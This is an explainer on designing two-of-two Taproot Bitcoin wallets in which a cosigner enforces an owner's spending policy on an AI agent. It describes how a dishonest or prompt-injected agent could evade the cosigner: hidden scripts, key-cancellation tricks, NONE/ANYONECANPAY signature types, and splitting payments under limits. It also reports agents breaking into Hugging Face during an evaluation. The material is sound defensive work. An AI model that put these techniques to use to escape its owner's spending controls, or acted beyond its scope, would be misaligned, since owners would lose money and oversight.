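# Co-signed Bitcoin wallets for AI agents: two-of-two Taproot designs, timelocked recovery and fee limits

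## How is bitcoin spent, and why not give an agent its own key?

Bitcoin is a digital currency that runs without a bank or other central operator. A network of computers, called nodes, keeps a shared public record of payments, called the blockchain. The nodes accept a new payment if it carries a valid digital signature from the right private key. A private key is a large secret number, and any person or program that has it can spend the money.

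An AI agent, here an AI system that prepares Bitcoin transactions, can hold its own wallet, but it can also empty that wallet through a single mistake. A co-signed wallet divides the power to spend between two keys. The agent has one, and a second signer, the cosigner, has the other and uses it only for payments that follow the owner's rules. After a waiting period, the owner can recover the money without the agent.

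### One payment, from coin to confirmation

A Bitcoin wallet holds separate coins, also called unspent transaction outputs or UTXOs, rather than a running balance like a bank account's. Each coin is an amount created by an earlier transaction, with a condition on who may spend it. Suppose an agent's wallet holds one coin of 100,000 sats (a sat is one hundred-millionth of a bitcoin) and the agent wants to buy a dataset for 30,000 sats.

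The wallet software builds a transaction with one input and two outputs. The input identifies the coin by the ID of the transaction that created it and the coin's position among that transaction's outputs. The first output pays 30,000 sats to the seller. The second returns 69,550 sats as change to an address in the agent's own wallet, because a transaction always spends a coin whole. In *Bitcoin*, the 2008 paper that proposed the system, Nakamoto already described a normal transaction as having at most two outputs, one for the payment and one for the change.

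The two outputs add up to 99,550 sats, 450 less than the input. The difference is the miner fee, which goes to whoever includes the transaction in the blockchain. Saylor Academy's *What's in a Transaction?* explains that the transaction format has no field for the fee, and miners collect whatever the outputs leave over. If this transaction takes up 150 virtual bytes of block space, its feerate is 3 sats per virtual byte.

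Suppose a bug makes the software leave out the change output. The transaction is still valid, because the outputs do not exceed the input. The seller still receives 30,000 sats, and the miner receives the other 70,000.

The wallet has to sign a transaction before the network will accept it, and the signature is tied to that particular transaction. *BIP 341* (Bitcoin Improvement Proposal 341; Wuille, Nick and Towns, 2020) is the standard for Bitcoin's newer Taproot outputs. Its default signature covers all the coins going in, their amounts and all the outputs, so changing an amount by even one sat afterwards makes the signature invalid. Bitcoin also allows signatures that leave some inputs or outputs open for others to alter, so a careful signer checks the signature type as well as the payment.

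The wallet then broadcasts the transaction. Nodes pass it on, and a miner puts it in a block, which is its first confirmation. Blocks arrive roughly every ten minutes, and each one makes the earlier ones harder to rewrite. Nakamoto calculated that an attacker with a tenth of the network's computing power has less than a 0.1% chance of overtaking the honest chain once five blocks have followed the one containing the payment. Against an attacker with 30% of the power, reaching the same level of assurance takes 24 blocks. An owner who notices a bad payment the next morning can only ask the recipient to send the money back.

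### Conditions a coin can carry

The condition for spending a coin is a short program in a language called Script. The simplest condition requires one signature from one key. A multisignature condition lists several keys and how many of them must sign, such as two-of-three or two-of-two. In a two-of-two wallet, neither signer can spend without the other. Either can also block all spending by refusing to sign or by losing a key, so the wallet needs another way to spend the coins.

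Two signers on different machines need to pass an unfinished transaction back and forth. The common format for this is the partially signed Bitcoin transaction, or PSBT. *BIP 0174* (Chow, 2017) introduced it because each wallet program had until then handled the exchange in its own way. A PSBT contains the unsigned transaction and what a signer needs to judge it: the amount and condition of each coin it spends, and information about which keys belong to which inputs and outputs. In a co-signed wallet, the agent's software creates the PSBT, adds the agent's signature and sends the file to the cosigner. The cosigner works out where the money would go and either adds its own signature to the file or declines. Once both have signed, any program can assemble the final transaction and broadcast it.

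A transaction input points to a coin but does not state its value, so a signer that has only the bare transaction and no copy of the blockchain cannot compute the fee. Chow's format supplies the missing amounts. A Taproot signature commits to the amounts of all the inputs, so if someone gives the signer a false amount, the resulting signature is invalid.

Spending conditions can also depend on time. An absolute timelock (CLTV, after the name of its instruction in Script) permits a way of spending only from a set date or block height onwards. A relative timelock (CSV) counts from the confirmation of each coin. For example, an absolute timelock of 1 July opens the locked way of spending on that day for every coin in the wallet, including one that arrived on 30 June. With a relative timelock of 90 days, or about 12,960 blocks, that way of spending stays closed for the 30 June coin until late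 September, and moving the coin to a new address in the same wallet restarts the 90 days. Both kinds of lock can only delay spending, because Script cannot make a permission expire, so a way of spending that has opened stays open for as long as the coin exists.

Taproot puts these pieces together. A Taproot coin offers two ways of spending:

- The key path takes one signature for the key written in the output. Observers see an ordinary signature and cannot tell whether other conditions existed.
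- The script path takes one of the scripts that the wallet committed to when it created the address. The spender reveals that script and satisfies it, and any others remain hidden.

The key in the output, Q, is computed from an internal key P and a hash that commits to the scripts: Q = P + hash(P‖m)·G, where m summarises the whole set of scripts and G is a fixed point on Bitcoin's elliptic curve. Adding a script later would change Q and therefore the address. Several parties can merge their keys into one P, and they must then sign for it jointly, using a protocol such as MuSig2. A co-signed wallet could use the merged key of the agent and cosigner as P and commit to a single script that lets the owner's key spend the bitcoin after 90 days.

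Wuille and colleagues explain that each path is enough to spend the coins. A timelock in a script therefore does not restrain someone who can sign for P alone.

### The rule that Script cannot enforce

Bitcoin offers no way to write a spending limit, say 50,000 sats a day, into a coin and have the network enforce it. Such a limit is probably the first control an owner would think of for an agent. As the Bitcoin cryptographer Andrew Poelstra explains in *CAT and Schnorr Tricks I*, Script has no access to the data of the transaction that spends the coin, so it can't limit the rate of spending or restrict where coins go.

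Script cannot restrict the amounts or addresses in a transaction, even though a signature covers all the outputs, because the signature check returns only a yes or no on whether the key's holder approved that exact transaction. A daily limit would also require a record of what the wallet had already spent that day, and Script keeps no record from one transaction to the next. Spark's *Bitcoin Covenants*, a vendor's explainer in circulation in May 2026, likewise explains that Script can require a certain key or block height but cannot require that a coin go to a certain address. Proposals to lift this restriction are called covenants, and *ColliderScript*, a 2024 paper on building them without changing Bitcoin, lists rate-limited wallets among the things they would make possible.

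The network can require a second signature, so the owner can have a cosigner enforce the daily limit. The cosigner is a server or hardware device that reads each proposed transaction, adds up what has left the wallet since midnight, and signs or declines according to a set of rules called the policy. If it mistakenly signs a payment of 500,000 sats that exceeds the limit, every node will accept the payment, because nodes don't check the policy.

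### Four ways to lose the money with a sole key

*Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026), a survey of 317 works, contrasts blockchain transactions with requests to an ordinary web service such as a weather feed. An agent can repeat a wrong weather request with little harm, but it cannot undo a wrong transaction. The access key for a web service can carry narrow permissions, whereas a private key is what Algithami calls a bearer asset, meaning that whoever holds it has full control, which nobody can revoke. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security of agents that trade and pay, describes an "agent-as-wallet-holder" pattern in which the language model controls the private keys directly or has standing authority to sign. Its example is OpenClaw, an open-source framework for autonomous agents.

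One danger is simple error. Language models give different outputs on different runs and sometimes invent facts. An agent might pay the same invoice twice, or mistake an amount in sats for one in bitcoin, a hundred-million-fold error. Bitcoin addresses contain a checksum that catches most typing errors, but it can't detect a valid address that belongs to the wrong payee.

Another risk is prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material that the agent reads. An agent looking up a price might find a line on the seller's page telling it to send a refundable deposit to some address first. The model receives its owner's instructions and the seller's page as one stream of text, and it may follow the planted instructions. The resulting payment is valid under Bitcoin's rules because it has a correct signature from the correct key. Algithami notes that the descriptions agents read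 to learn what a software tool does can also contain such instructions.

An attacker who takes over the computer running the agent can copy a key held in a file or in memory and spend the coins from elsewhere, without having to deceive the model. Limits in the agent's prompt or wallet software do not prevent this, because the copied key works without either. Mao and colleagues list malicious add-ons as another way to drain an agent's wallet.

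Finally, an agent may act outside its assigned scope even when no outsider is involved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

It is hard to tell how often any of this costs someone bitcoin. Both surveys deal largely with Ethereum and similar systems, although Bitcoin also has final payments and bearer keys. Mao and colleagues derived their twelve routes of attack by asking, for each pair of layers in an agent system, whether a failure in one could cause harm in the other. Their list is therefore best read as a set of possible attacks, without estimates of how often they happen. They mark three of the twelve as more speculative because direct evidence is lacking.

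If the agent holds the only key, the owner could lose the whole wallet in any of the four cases. The owner can limit the loss by keeping very little in the wallet, which may well be enough if the agent only needs small sums. This doesn't work if the agent needs larger sums. It also fails if the agent needs refills so often that the owner automates them, because the refilling program then holds a key worth stealing.

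### Agents with bitcoin and no cosigner

On 11 February 2026, Lightning Labs released open-source tools that let agents pay over Lightning, a network of payment channels built on Bitcoin for small, fast payments (*The Agents Are Here and They Want to Transact*, 2026). An agent that requests a paid web resource receives an invoice, pays it and gets the resource, without signing up for an account.

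The recommended set-up uses two machines. The agent's machine runs a "watch-only" Lightning node, which handles payments but has no private keys. The node requests signatures over an authenticated connection from a signer machine, which holds the keys and stays off the public network. A standalone mode, which stores the keys locally, is also available for tests and small experiments.

The agent uses a macaroon, an access token whose permissions the owner can narrow. Lightning Labs supplies five preset roles. According to ClawHub's *lnd macaroon bakery*, the listing for the tool that makes these tokens, an agent with the pay-only role can pay and decode invoices and read basic node information, but it cannot create invoices, open channels or see the balance. The owner can add a ceiling for each request, and a token can also cap total spending at the node.

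These controls deal well with some of the four dangers. The total cap bounds what a confused or manipulated agent can spend, and an intruder on the agent's machine finds no key to copy. Lightning Labs claims exactly that much, namely that such an intruder cannot extract the keys. Using them from a distance is another matter. In the recommended layout the node that enforces the cap runs on the agent's machine, and Lightning Labs describes no check of amounts or payees at the signer. An intruder with full control of that machine could plausibly bypass the cap and have the signer approve payments of the intruder's choosing. (Lightning channels do lock their coins to two keys, but the second belongs to the channel partner, who has no reason to police the owner's spending.)

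A cosigner puts the check on the other side of that boundary, along with a key that the network requires for spending. The arrangement is only worthwhile if each party's power has a definite limit. That includes the owner's, because if the recovery key worked immediately, a thief who stole it could spend the bitcoin with that key alone.

| Role | Should be able to do alone | Should not be able to do alone |
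|---|---|---|
| Agent | Prepare a transaction and add its own signature | Complete a payment, or change the policy |
| Cosigner | Decline to sign | Spend any coin, or keep the owner from the money for good |
| Owner | Set the policy, and recover the coins once the timelock has run out | Use the recovery path before then |

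## How does a two-of-two Taproot output stop an agent spending alone?

An agent cannot spend a co-signed Taproot coin alone if it cannot sign for the coin's internal key without the cosigner and none of the coin's scripts accepts the agent's signature by itself. If either condition fails, the agent can spend the whole coin without the cosigner. A sound two-of-two and a broken one look the same on the blockchain, so the address doesn't show whether both conditions hold.

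### From keys to an address

A private key a has the public key A = a·G, where G is the fixed curve point mentioned earlier. Software can compute A from a instantly, but nobody knows a practical way to compute a from A. Adding two public keys gives the public key for the sum of their private keys, so a·G + c·G = (a + c)·G. Both the two-of-two and the attacks on it rely on this additive property.

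Wallet software builds the output in four steps:

1. It chooses the internal key, P.
2. It writes the scripts and hashes each one together with a version number. If there are several, it hashes the results in pairs until a single hash remains. That hash is m, the root of the script tree. With only one script, m is simply that script's hash.
3. It joins P and m end to end (written P‖m) and hashes them, which gives a number t.
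4. It adds t·G to the internal key, which gives the output key Q.

These steps spell out the earlier formula, with t standing for the hash:

Q = P + hash(P‖m)·G = P + t·G

The address is an encoding of Q. (The output stores only one coordinate of the point, so real software sometimes has to flip the sign of a key. The formulas here leave that out.)

If p is the private key for the internal key P, the private key for Q is p + t. Anyone who knows p and the scripts can compute it and spend the coin. Spending through a script instead requires revealing P, the script and any neighbouring hashes in the tree. Nodes recompute Q from these and run the script only if the result matches the output. To add a new script to an existing coin, a thief would have to find another tree that leads to the same Q, which the hash function makes infeasible.

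### Two designs that require both signatures

The MuSig2 design is the earlier example of a co-signed wallet, with P merged from the agent's key A and the cosigner's key C, and the owner's recovery path as the only script. Everyday payments use the key path. A wallet's descriptor is a line of text from which compatible software can rebuild its addresses. For this design it could be:

`tr(musig(A,C)/0/*,and_v(v:pk(O/0/*),older(12960)))`

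tr stands for a Taproot output, with the internal key first and the scripts after it. *BIP 390* (Chow, 2024) defines musig(). The ending /0/* produces a numbered series of keys, so the wallet can use a new address for each payment. O is the owner's recovery key, and older(12960) sets the 90-day timelock.

In the script design, P is a key that nobody can sign for, here N. This closes the key path, and the two-of-two becomes a script of its own next to the recovery script:

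`tr(N,{multi_a(2,A/0/*,C/0/*),and_v(v:pk(O/0/*),older(12960))})`

The multi_a part, which Wuille and Chow (2024), in *BIP 387*, specify, produces this script:

`A CHECKSIG C CHECKSIGADD 2 NUMEQUAL`

The first check yields 1 for a valid signature from A, the second adds 1 for a valid signature from C, and the script ends by requiring a total of 2. Bitcoin Institutions' *Taproot Vault*, which documents a pilot project, gives an example with the same structure. One script lets an administrator spend alone after 144 blocks, or about a day, and another lets any two of three committee members spend immediately.

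The owner needs some assurance that N has no known private key. Wuille and colleagues provide a point H, which they made by hashing G and using the result as a coordinate. They did not start from a private key, and finding one would require breaking the curve's security. If a wallet uses H itself as N, its first script spend reveals that the key path was never usable. To hide this, Wuille and colleagues recommend using H + r·G, where r is a random number. The wallet can show r to the owner, who can repeat the addition to confirm that N was derived from H. Knowing r does not help anyone spend, because H's private key is still unknown.

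The designs differ noticeably in the size of a spend, and therefore in fees. In an account published by the technical newsletter Bitcoin Optech, the custody company BitGo reports that spending one coin through the MuSig2 key path takes 57.5 vB. BitGo's older two-of-three format (native SegWit, the generation before Taproot) takes 104.5 vB, and a Taproot script with two signature checks takes 107.5 vB. The older format's figure includes a third key that an agent's wallet may not have. By the same count, a two-of-two in that format needs about 96 vB, and the multi_a script above needs 108 vB.

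| | MuSig2 design | Script design |
|---|---|---|
| Size of one input in normal use | 57.5 vB | about 108 vB |
| What a normal payment reveals | One ordinary signature | Both public keys, the two-of-two script and the existence of another script |
| Exchange between signers | Nonces first, then partial signatures | One signature each, in either order |
| Secret to keep between messages | A nonce that must never serve twice | None |

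The fee difference is about 150 sats for each coin spent at 3 sats per vB, and about 2,500 at 50 sats per vB. This would add up for an agent that pays small invoices all day, but it hardly matters for one that makes a few larger payments a week.

The tools for the script design are also more settled. Bitcoin Core, the most widely used node software, has supported multi_a since version 24.0, whereas Chow's specification of musig() was still a draft in July 2026.

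### How two signers make one signature

Taproot uses Schnorr signatures. To sign alone, a wallet with private key a draws a fresh secret number k, the nonce, and publishes R = k·G. It then computes e = hash(R‖A‖tx), where tx is the transaction data, and s = k + e·a. The signature is the pair (R, s), and anyone can check that s·G = R + e·A. The nonce hides the private key, since anyone who learned k could compute a = (s − k)/e.

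Nick, Ruffing and Jin (2022), in *BIP 327*, specify how several signers produce such a pair together without showing each other their private keys.

They start by combining the public keys:

P = u·A + v·C

The coefficients u and v come from hashing the full list of keys, except that the standard fixes one of them at 1 to save work. Each side can compute both coefficients on its own once it has the other's public key.

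For each payment, the signers then exchange nonces. The agent draws two secret numbers, j₁ and j₂, and sends the points J₁ = j₁·G and J₂ = j₂·G. The cosigner does the same with k₁ and k₂ and sends K₁ and K₂. Each side adds up the points and hashes the sums with Q and the transaction to get a number b, which ties the nonces to this payment. The joint nonce is:

R = (J₁ + K₁) + b·(J₂ + K₂)

Each side can now compute e = hash(R‖Q‖tx) and its own partial signature:

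agent: s₁ = j₁ + b·j₂ + e·u·a

cosigner: s₂ = k₁ + b·k₂ + e·v·c

Whoever has both adds them together, along with a term for the script tree:

s = s₁ + s₂ + e·t

The last term needs no secret, because t is computed from P and the scripts. Multiplying s by G gives s·G = R + e·(u·A + v·C + t·G) = R + e·Q. This is the ordinary check for a single signature under Q, so nodes accept the signature and observers cannot tell that two parties signed. The agent cannot complete the signature alone because computing s₂ requires c, the cosigner's private key.

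The transaction enters both b and e. A cosigner that computes these numbers itself, from a transaction it has read, knows what it is approving. Nick and colleagues warn that someone who can tamper with the stored results has full control over the message the victim signs. A cosigner should therefore never accept b or e as finished numbers from the agent's software. (Blinded variants of MuSig2 hide the transaction from the cosigner on purpose.)

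### A nonce that serves twice

Suppose a cosigner with private key c uses the same nonce k for two transactions. In the simple one-signer form, its signatures are:

s = k + e·c

s′ = k + e′·c

Anyone who sees both s and s′ can subtract one from the other, which cancels the nonce k and leaves c = (s − s′) / (e − e′). For example, let k = 20 and c = 7. If e = 3, then s = 20 + 3 × 7 = 41, and if e′ = 5, then s′ = 20 + 5 × 7 = 55. Dividing the difference of 14 by 2 gives c = 7.

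In MuSig2 each nonce is a pair and the coefficient b changes from one payment to the next, so two partial signatures from the same pair give two equations with three unknowns. A third is enough to calculate the key with plain algebra. Nick and colleagues warn that even two can be enough, and they forbid any reuse of a nonce pair.

A leak of the cosigner's key, c, is more serious than a leak of the agent's key. A thief with only the agent's key still needs the cosigner's approval for every payment. But the cosigner sends its partial signatures to the agent, the party it is meant to restrain. If the agent or an intruder on its machine obtained c, they would hold both keys and could ignore every limit.

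Ordinary wallets avoid reusing a nonce across different transactions by deriving it from the private key and the transaction. The same transaction always gets the same nonce and signature, which is harmless. Two MuSig2 signers cannot both do this safely. An agent could ask the cosigner to sign one transaction twice and send different nonces each time. The cosigner would derive the same k₁ and k₂, but e would change because the joint nonce R includes the agent's contribution. MuSig2 signers therefore normally draw random nonces and store them between the two rounds of messages.

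### Restarts, backups and copies of the cosigner

Storing a nonce safely is hard when messages go missing. *PSBT/MuSig2 coordination over Nostr relays*, a note posted for discussion in September 2026, examines this problem for signers who communicate over Nostr, an open protocol in which independent servers (relays) forward messages. Relays may deliver a message late, twice or out of order.

The danger arises during an ordinary retry. The cosigner receives the agent's nonces and signs, but its answer never arrives. After a timeout, different nonces come in for the same session. If the cosigner kept its secret nonce and signs again with it, it exposes its key. Under the note's rule, the cosigner destroys the secret nonce as it signs and saves the finished partial signature, so it can answer any repeat request with the same bytes. If conflicting values arrive for the same session, it aborts,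 and a new attempt starts with a new session and fresh nonces.

Restoring a backup can undo that protection. Suppose an operator takes a snapshot of the cosigner's server after it has drawn a nonce but before it has signed. The server signs, then crashes an hour later, and the operator restores the snapshot. The restored server holds the old nonce but has no record that it was used. According to the note, the same thing can happen when session data is synchronised between devices or one signer runs on two devices at once. The note recommends keeping session data on one device by default, outside all backups. A wallet that needs sessions to survive a restart should permanently record that a nonce is spent before releasing the signature. The note presents all this as a sketch with open problems, and says that testing can find faults in careless software but doesn't prove the rules sufficient.

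Software makers reached similar answers earlier. A proposal to add MuSig2 signing to Bitcoin Core, *wallet* (achow101, 2024), keeps secret nonces only in memory, so a restart means starting the signing process again. It doesn't store them in the wallet file because people back up that file by copying it, and the software cannot stop them from restoring an old copy. In the same discussion, a developer at the hardware wallet maker Ledger described a plan to store nonces in the device's permanent memory, which nobody can back up, and erase them before signing starts.

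A cosigner can also avoid storing nonces. While the standard was still in draft, BitGo's engineers noticed that the last signer to contribute a nonce can derive it safely. In an agent's wallet, this would naturally be the cosigner. The agent sends the transaction with its nonces J₁ and J₂. The cosigner hashes its private key together with those nonces, Q and the transaction to get k₁ and k₂, then returns its public nonces and partial signature in one reply. If the agent changes its nonces, the cosigner's nonces change too, and an exact repeat of the request produces the same signature. Because the cosigner stores no nonces, restoring it from a backup can't bring back an old one.

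BitGo runs this mode on its hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices for storing keys. The mode also suits a cosigner with copies of its key in two data centres. A reviewer in *Add BIP MuSig2*, the developers' discussion of the draft standard, pointed out that without it, a signer who creates a nonce at one copy and signs at the other has no safeguard against reuse. Only one signer can use this mode, so the agent's software must still guard its own nonces. Nick and colleagues corrected the description of this mode in July 2024 and again in January 2026, so builders should check which version of the standard their library follows.

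The script design has none of these problems because each signer makes a complete signature with its own key, so the ordinary derived nonce is safe. If a cosigner lacks the derived-nonce mode and runs on a cloud server that someone else snapshots, the script design is probably worth the fee for an extra 50 vB or so per input.

### Set-up mistakes that void the two-of-two

One mistake takes a single wrong entry in the descriptor:

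`tr(A,multi_a(2,A,C))`

If the agent's key is the internal key, the agent can spend through the key path with one signature, even though the script correctly requires both. Ordinary tests would not reveal this, because as long as the agent's software sends payments through the script, the cosigner sees every request and can block it by refusing to sign. An internal key that someone merely claims is unspendable is just as dangerous, since whoever generated it may have kept the private key.

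Another mistake is to combine keys by plain addition, P = A + C. If the agent's software receives C before announcing its own key, it can announce A − C instead of A. C then cancels out of the sum, leaving A, which the agent can sign for alone. In MuSig2 the coefficients depend on the whole list of keys, so changing the announced key changes them too, and the cancellation fails. Requiring each party to prove it knows its private key also blocks this trick, because the agent does not know the private key for A − C.

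That proof does not stop a related attack, which Wuille and colleagues describe with two parties named Alice and Mallory. Suppose the cosigner and the agent add their keys and use the sum directly as the output key, with no scripts. A dishonest agent can then proceed as follows:

1. It waits for the cosigner's key C and computes P = A + C.
2. It writes a script that accepts its own signature alone and computes t = hash(P‖m) for that script.
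3. It announces A + t·G as its public key. It knows the matching private key, a + t, so it passes the test.
4. Both sides compute the output key as (A + t·G) + C, which equals P + t·G.

The agent can hide a script in a Taproot output that looks to the cosigner like the sum of two keys, then reveal the script at any time and take the money. This attack works only if the keys are simply added together and the output key has no script commitment on top. MuSig2 prevents it because the coefficients change unpredictably with the key the agent announces, so the agent cannot aim for a particular combined key. As a further precaution, Wuille and colleagues advise wallets that need no scripts to add hash(P)·G to the combined key P anyway, which commits the coin to an unusable script path.

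MuSig2 does not protect the owner from an extra script in the tree. The agent's software could combine the keys honestly but build the tree from the recovery script plus one that accepts A alone. If it shows the owner only the finished address, the owner has no reason to object. The cosigner may also miss the extra script if the agent supplies t as a bare number, so a careful cosigner computes t from the scripts. Nick and colleagues tell signers to obtain adjustments like t by following a specification, usually by computing a hash, and leave open whether accepting arbitrary ones weakens MuSig2.

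An agent may be able to spend alone if the owner derives both private keys from one wallet seed to avoid keeping a second backup. In the common "unhardened" form of derivation, anyone with the parent's extended public key can calculate the difference between two sibling private keys. An agent that knows this difference can add it to its own private key to get the cosigner's.

*Caution on tweaking in bip 327* (AdamISZ, 2025) describes a weakness that can be exploited without a stolen key. An attacker who controls the connection can answer the first device's nonces with suitable multiples of the same nonces, then work out the second partial signature from the first, using only the public difference between the keys. Jonas Nick, a co-author of the standard, replied that the owner of the seed had still authorised that transaction, so whether this counts as insecure depends on the definition.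 It matters for a co-signed agent because the agent's approval would be enough to spend, and the cosigner's checks would never run. Nick agreed that the standard should mention the problem, but the developers closed the proposed change in July 2026 without adopting it, and one of the standard's co-authors said he would return to the issue later.

### Rebuilding the address before funding

The owner can catch a wrong internal key or an extra script by rebuilding the address from the descriptor before sending any money. *BIP 386* (Wuille and Chow, 2021) defines exactly how a descriptor's internal key and scripts determine the output key, so any correct program derives the same address from the same descriptor. Adding a script or changing the internal key changes the address.

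The check takes a few minutes:

1. Get the agent's public key from the agent's machine and the cosigner's from the cosigner, over separate channels.
2. Read the whole descriptor. Confirm that the internal key is either musig() of those two keys or a key that provably comes from H, and that no script accepts the agent's key alone.
3. Load the descriptor into an independent wallet program, on a machine that the agent does not control.
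4. Compare the first few addresses with those the agent's software shows.

Reading the descriptor matters as much as comparing the addresses, because if the descriptor is wrong, both programs will produce the same unsafe address. The separate channels matter because an agent's set-up program could generate both keys and label one as the cosigner's. All the addresses would still match, but the agent would hold both keys. The owner also needs to know that the keys come from different seeds, which the public keys alone may not show.

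The check has to come before any deposit because a hidden script can be used to spend a coin as soon as it arrives. After that, the owner can only try to move the money to a correctly built address before the agent spends it. For the same reason, taking deposit addresses from the owner's copy of the wallet is safer than taking them from the agent.

### Adding the owner as a third signer

Some owners will want to act immediately if the agent or the cosigner fails. A two-of-three wallet allows this by giving the owner a third key, so that any two of the three can spend. MuSig2 needs every signer whose key is combined, so combining all three keys would need all three signers to spend. BitGo instead put the pair it expected to use most, the customer's key and its own, on the key path. The other two pairs, which each include a backup key, have their own scripts.

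For an agent's wallet, the same arrangement could be:

`tr(musig(A,C)/0/*,{and_v(v:pk(A/0/*),pk(O/0/*)),and_v(v:pk(C/0/*),pk(O/1/*))})`

The agent and cosigner make everyday payments at 57.5 vB per input. The owner can sign with the cosigner to rescue the coins from a broken agent, or with the agent if the cosigner disappears. Spending with either of these pairs takes 107.5 vB per input, by BitGo's figures, which is acceptable because these spends should be rare. BitGo chose ordinary signature checks for them because a backup key may be hard to reach, or may be held in software that does not support MuSig2. It also found that two separate two-key scripts are slightly cheaper to spend than a single script listing all three keys.

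BitGo left out a script path for the two keys that sign everyday payments, since customers who need one can use its earlier wallet type. An agent's wallet might benefit from including one, because the two signers could then continue with ordinary signatures, at a higher fee, if the cosigner loses track of its nonces.

The two-of-three gives the cosigner a weaker role, because the owner and agent can spend immediately without the cosigner, and so can a thief who has stolen both of their keys. If the agent and cosigner both fail, the owner also cannot recover the funds alone unless the wallet adds a timelocked script that allows it.

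### A reported two-of-two between agents

aibtcdev's *Taproot Multisig Skill* (2026), an add-on for AI agents, claims that an agent named Arc completed a two-of-two Taproot transaction with real money on Bitcoin's main network in block 937,849, and a three-of-three in block 938,206. The add-on uses CHECKSIGADD, which suggests that its scripts check each signature separately instead of using MuSig2.

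The listing gives block heights but no transaction IDs or addresses, so the claim rests on the project's word. With a transaction ID, anyone could confirm the payment and check the internal key, which a script spend publishes. They could compare that key with H, or recompute it if the project released its random number r. Under the add-on's instructions, each agent registers its "internal public key" with a coordinator. That is a normal name for an agent's individual Taproot key, but it is also the name of the one field in the shared descriptor where that key must not go.

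A correctly built two-of-two between agents protects against the theft of one key, and perhaps against one agent's random slip. But two agents that run on the same model and read the same planted instruction may both sign the same bad payment. An independent cosigner with fixed rules applies the owner's policy regardless of any text on a seller's web page.

### Coins that stay put for years

A Taproot output shows its public key as soon as it receives money, whereas most earlier types show only a hash until someone spends the coin. If quantum computers become large enough to calculate private keys from public ones, an attacker could compute the private key behind Q and spend through the key path, bypassing the cosigner and the timelock. Setting the internal key to N would not prevent this, because Q still has a private key and the design relies on nobody being able to find it. Wuille and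 colleagues considered hashes very weak protection, because a payment reveals the key while it waits for confirmation and a large share of all bitcoin already sits behind visible keys. The exposure lasts as long as the coin stays in place, so it matters little for a wallet that an agent empties and refills every few weeks. A worried owner can keep long-term savings in an older, hash-based address that has never been spent from, and top up the agent's wallet from there.

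## What does the cosigner check before it signs?

A cosigner gets each PSBT from a computer that an attacker may control, so it can't trust anything in the file. The earlier dataset purchase spends a coin of 100,000 sats, pays the seller 30,000 and returns 69,550 as change. Suppose the owner allows 40,000 sats per payment and 50,000 per day. Before comparing the 30,000 sats with those limits, the cosigner has to establish that the change returns to the wallet and that nobody can alter the transaction after the cosigner signs it.

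### Inputs, signature type and change

The cosigner first checks the inputs. It derives the wallet's addresses from its own copy of the wallet's descriptor and confirms that every coin in the PSBT is at one of them. It uses its own copy because an attacker could write the PSBT's description of the keys and scripts so that an outside address appears to belong to the wallet. Foundation, which makes the Passport hardware wallets, has a signing app for the Liana wallet that signs a PSBT only if it matches a registered descriptor. The Coldcard, another hardware wallet, has an "HSM (hardware security module) mode" for signing without a person present. According to instructions from the wallet company Nunchuk, in that mode the device does not register a new wallet from a PSBT.

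Next comes the signature type, which a PSBT can request in a field of its own. The type determines which parts of the transaction the signature fixes:

| Signature type | What it fixes | What someone can change afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Default or ALL | All inputs and outputs | Neither |
| NONE | All inputs | Every output |
| SINGLE | All inputs, and the output in the same position as the signed input | The other outputs |
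| ALL, NONE or SINGLE with ANYONECANPAY | Only the signed input, plus the outputs as above | The other inputs, plus any outputs left open |

In the script design, where each party makes its own signature, an agent could request type NONE for the dataset purchase. The cosigner would see a harmless payment of 30,000 sats and sign. The agent could then replace both outputs with one that pays an attacker, add its own signature and broadcast the altered transaction. SINGLE would fix the payment to the seller but leave the 69,550 sats of change open to theft.

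ANYONECANPAY is dangerous even when the signature fixes the outputs. An agent could have the cosigner approve two small payments with identical outputs, each spending a different 100,000-sat coin. It could then merge them into one transaction that makes the payment once and gives the whole second coin to the miner as a fee.

Laz1m0v (2026), in *TEE-Hardened Autonomous Agent Wallet with Simplicity Pre-Execution*, described PRECOP, an experimental system that signs for agents inside an enclave. The enclave replaces the PSBT's description of the coin's spending condition with its own, and Laz1m0v asked reviewers whether it should also override the signature-type field. The enclave should either override that field or refuse any PSBT that requests an unusual signature type, since an agent that buys datasets doesn't need one.

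The cosigner then checks which outputs are change. The PSBT may label an output as change and give its position in the wallet's series of addresses. The cosigner derives the address at that position and compares its whole script with the output's script. Finding its own key there is not enough, because an output that either the agent or the cosigner can spend alone also contains that key.

Ordinary wallet software scans only a short way along the series of addresses, so the owner might never see money sent to address number two billion, even if that address belongs to the wallet. The Coldcard normally refuses any PSBT that triggers a warning, and Coldcard's *HSM Policy JSON File* lists odd key positions and oversized fees as typical causes.

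Every output that fails this comparison counts as a payment. The cosigner also has to limit the miner fee, which is not an output.

### Destination, amount and running total

A list of permitted addresses works well for an agent that pays the same few suppliers, but less well for one that buys from new sellers every day. In Coldcard's "ATTEST" mode, the list instead contains the addresses of approvers, and each payment output must carry a signature from one of them. A separate invoice system could then check a new seller and sign the output, as long as the agent can't access that system's key. The signature covers only the amount and the destination, so an agent could presumably reuse it in a second transaction and pay the invoice twice.

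A per-payment limit catches an agent that mistakes sats for bitcoin. It does little against an agent that an attacker has manipulated, because the agent can empty a wallet of one million sats with 25 payments of 40,000 sats each. Coldcard's documentation also notes that splitting the amount can get around such a limit.

The cosigner therefore also needs a running total of the agent's spending. If the total resets at midnight, an agent can spend 50,000 sats at 23:55 and another 50,000 at 00:05. A rolling total, which adds up the previous 24 hours at every request, prevents this. The Coldcard uses a fixed period that begins with the first payment, and its total resets when the period ends. By default, it sends the attached computer the amount already spent under each rule and the time the period will end. With such a device, up to twice the daily limit could leave the wallet within a few minutes.

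### Payments that need the owner

A payment above the limit may still be legitimate, so most designs let the owner approve it. The approval has to apply to one exact transaction. Otherwise an agent could get approval for a large invoice and use it for a different payment.

Coldcard's *HSM Security Notes* describes an office where an employee asks the person next to the device to type in a confirmation code, but a dishonest colleague uploads a different PSBT first and uses up the confirmation. To prevent this, Coldcard computes the six-digit code from the PSBT and a random value that the device chooses, so a code for one transaction almost never works for another.

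The owner also needs to see what they are approving. In HSM mode the Coldcard's screen shows no transaction details, so the person typing the code has to read the PSBT on another computer. If that is the agent's computer, an intruder can display a false amount or payee. A cosigner avoids this by showing, on its own screen, the amounts and addresses it has checked.

### Why the spend goes on record first

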